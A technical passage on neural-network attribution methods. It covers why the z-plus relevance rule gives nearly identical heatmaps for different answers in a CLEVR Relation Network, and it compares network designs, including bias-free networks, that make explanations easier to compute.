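Implementation invariance rules out different explanations for the same function. The z-plus rule also has the opposite problem, since it can give nearly the same explanation for different functions. Sixt and colleagues traced this to matrix products that approach rank one. Arras and colleagues suggested that the problem might matter only in very deep networks, because z-plus located objects well on CLEVR-XAI.

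Sixt and Landgraf tested this by training a Relation Network on the original CLEVR questions, which it answered with 93.5% accuracy. They computed 1,000 z-plus heatmaps for the correct answer and compared them with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type and for a different question. Changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, but changing the answer made no visible difference.

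The heatmap changes with the question because the network attaches the question to every pair of image positions. A new question therefore changes the activations in all later layers, whereas a new answer changes only where the backward pass starts. If someone altered the last layers to make the model answer "sphere" instead of "cube", the change would not be visible in the heatmap.

Even a perfect canonical form would not solve this problem, because it would guarantee only that equivalent networks receive equal explanations. A method whose explanations did not depend on the network would guarantee that too.

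### Networks built to be explained

One can also choose a structure that suits the explanation method before training, instead of rewriting the trained network. In a 2018 passage that Sixt and Landgraf quote, Montavon and colleagues recommended using fewer fully connected layers, so that relevance stays connected to the predicted concept as it propagates backward. The explanation still depends on the network's structure under this approach.

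Hesse and colleagues take the opposite approach, choosing networks without biases so that a simple method satisfies the axioms. In these networks, gradient times input matches Integrated Gradients, so a single backward pass replaces the roughly 20 to 300 gradient computations that Integrated Gradients usually needs. This makes the attributions fast enough to compute at every training step.

However, removing biases does not make z-plus invariant. The cancelling pair contains no biases, so in a network without them, z-plus can still assign most of the relevance to an input that does not affect the output.
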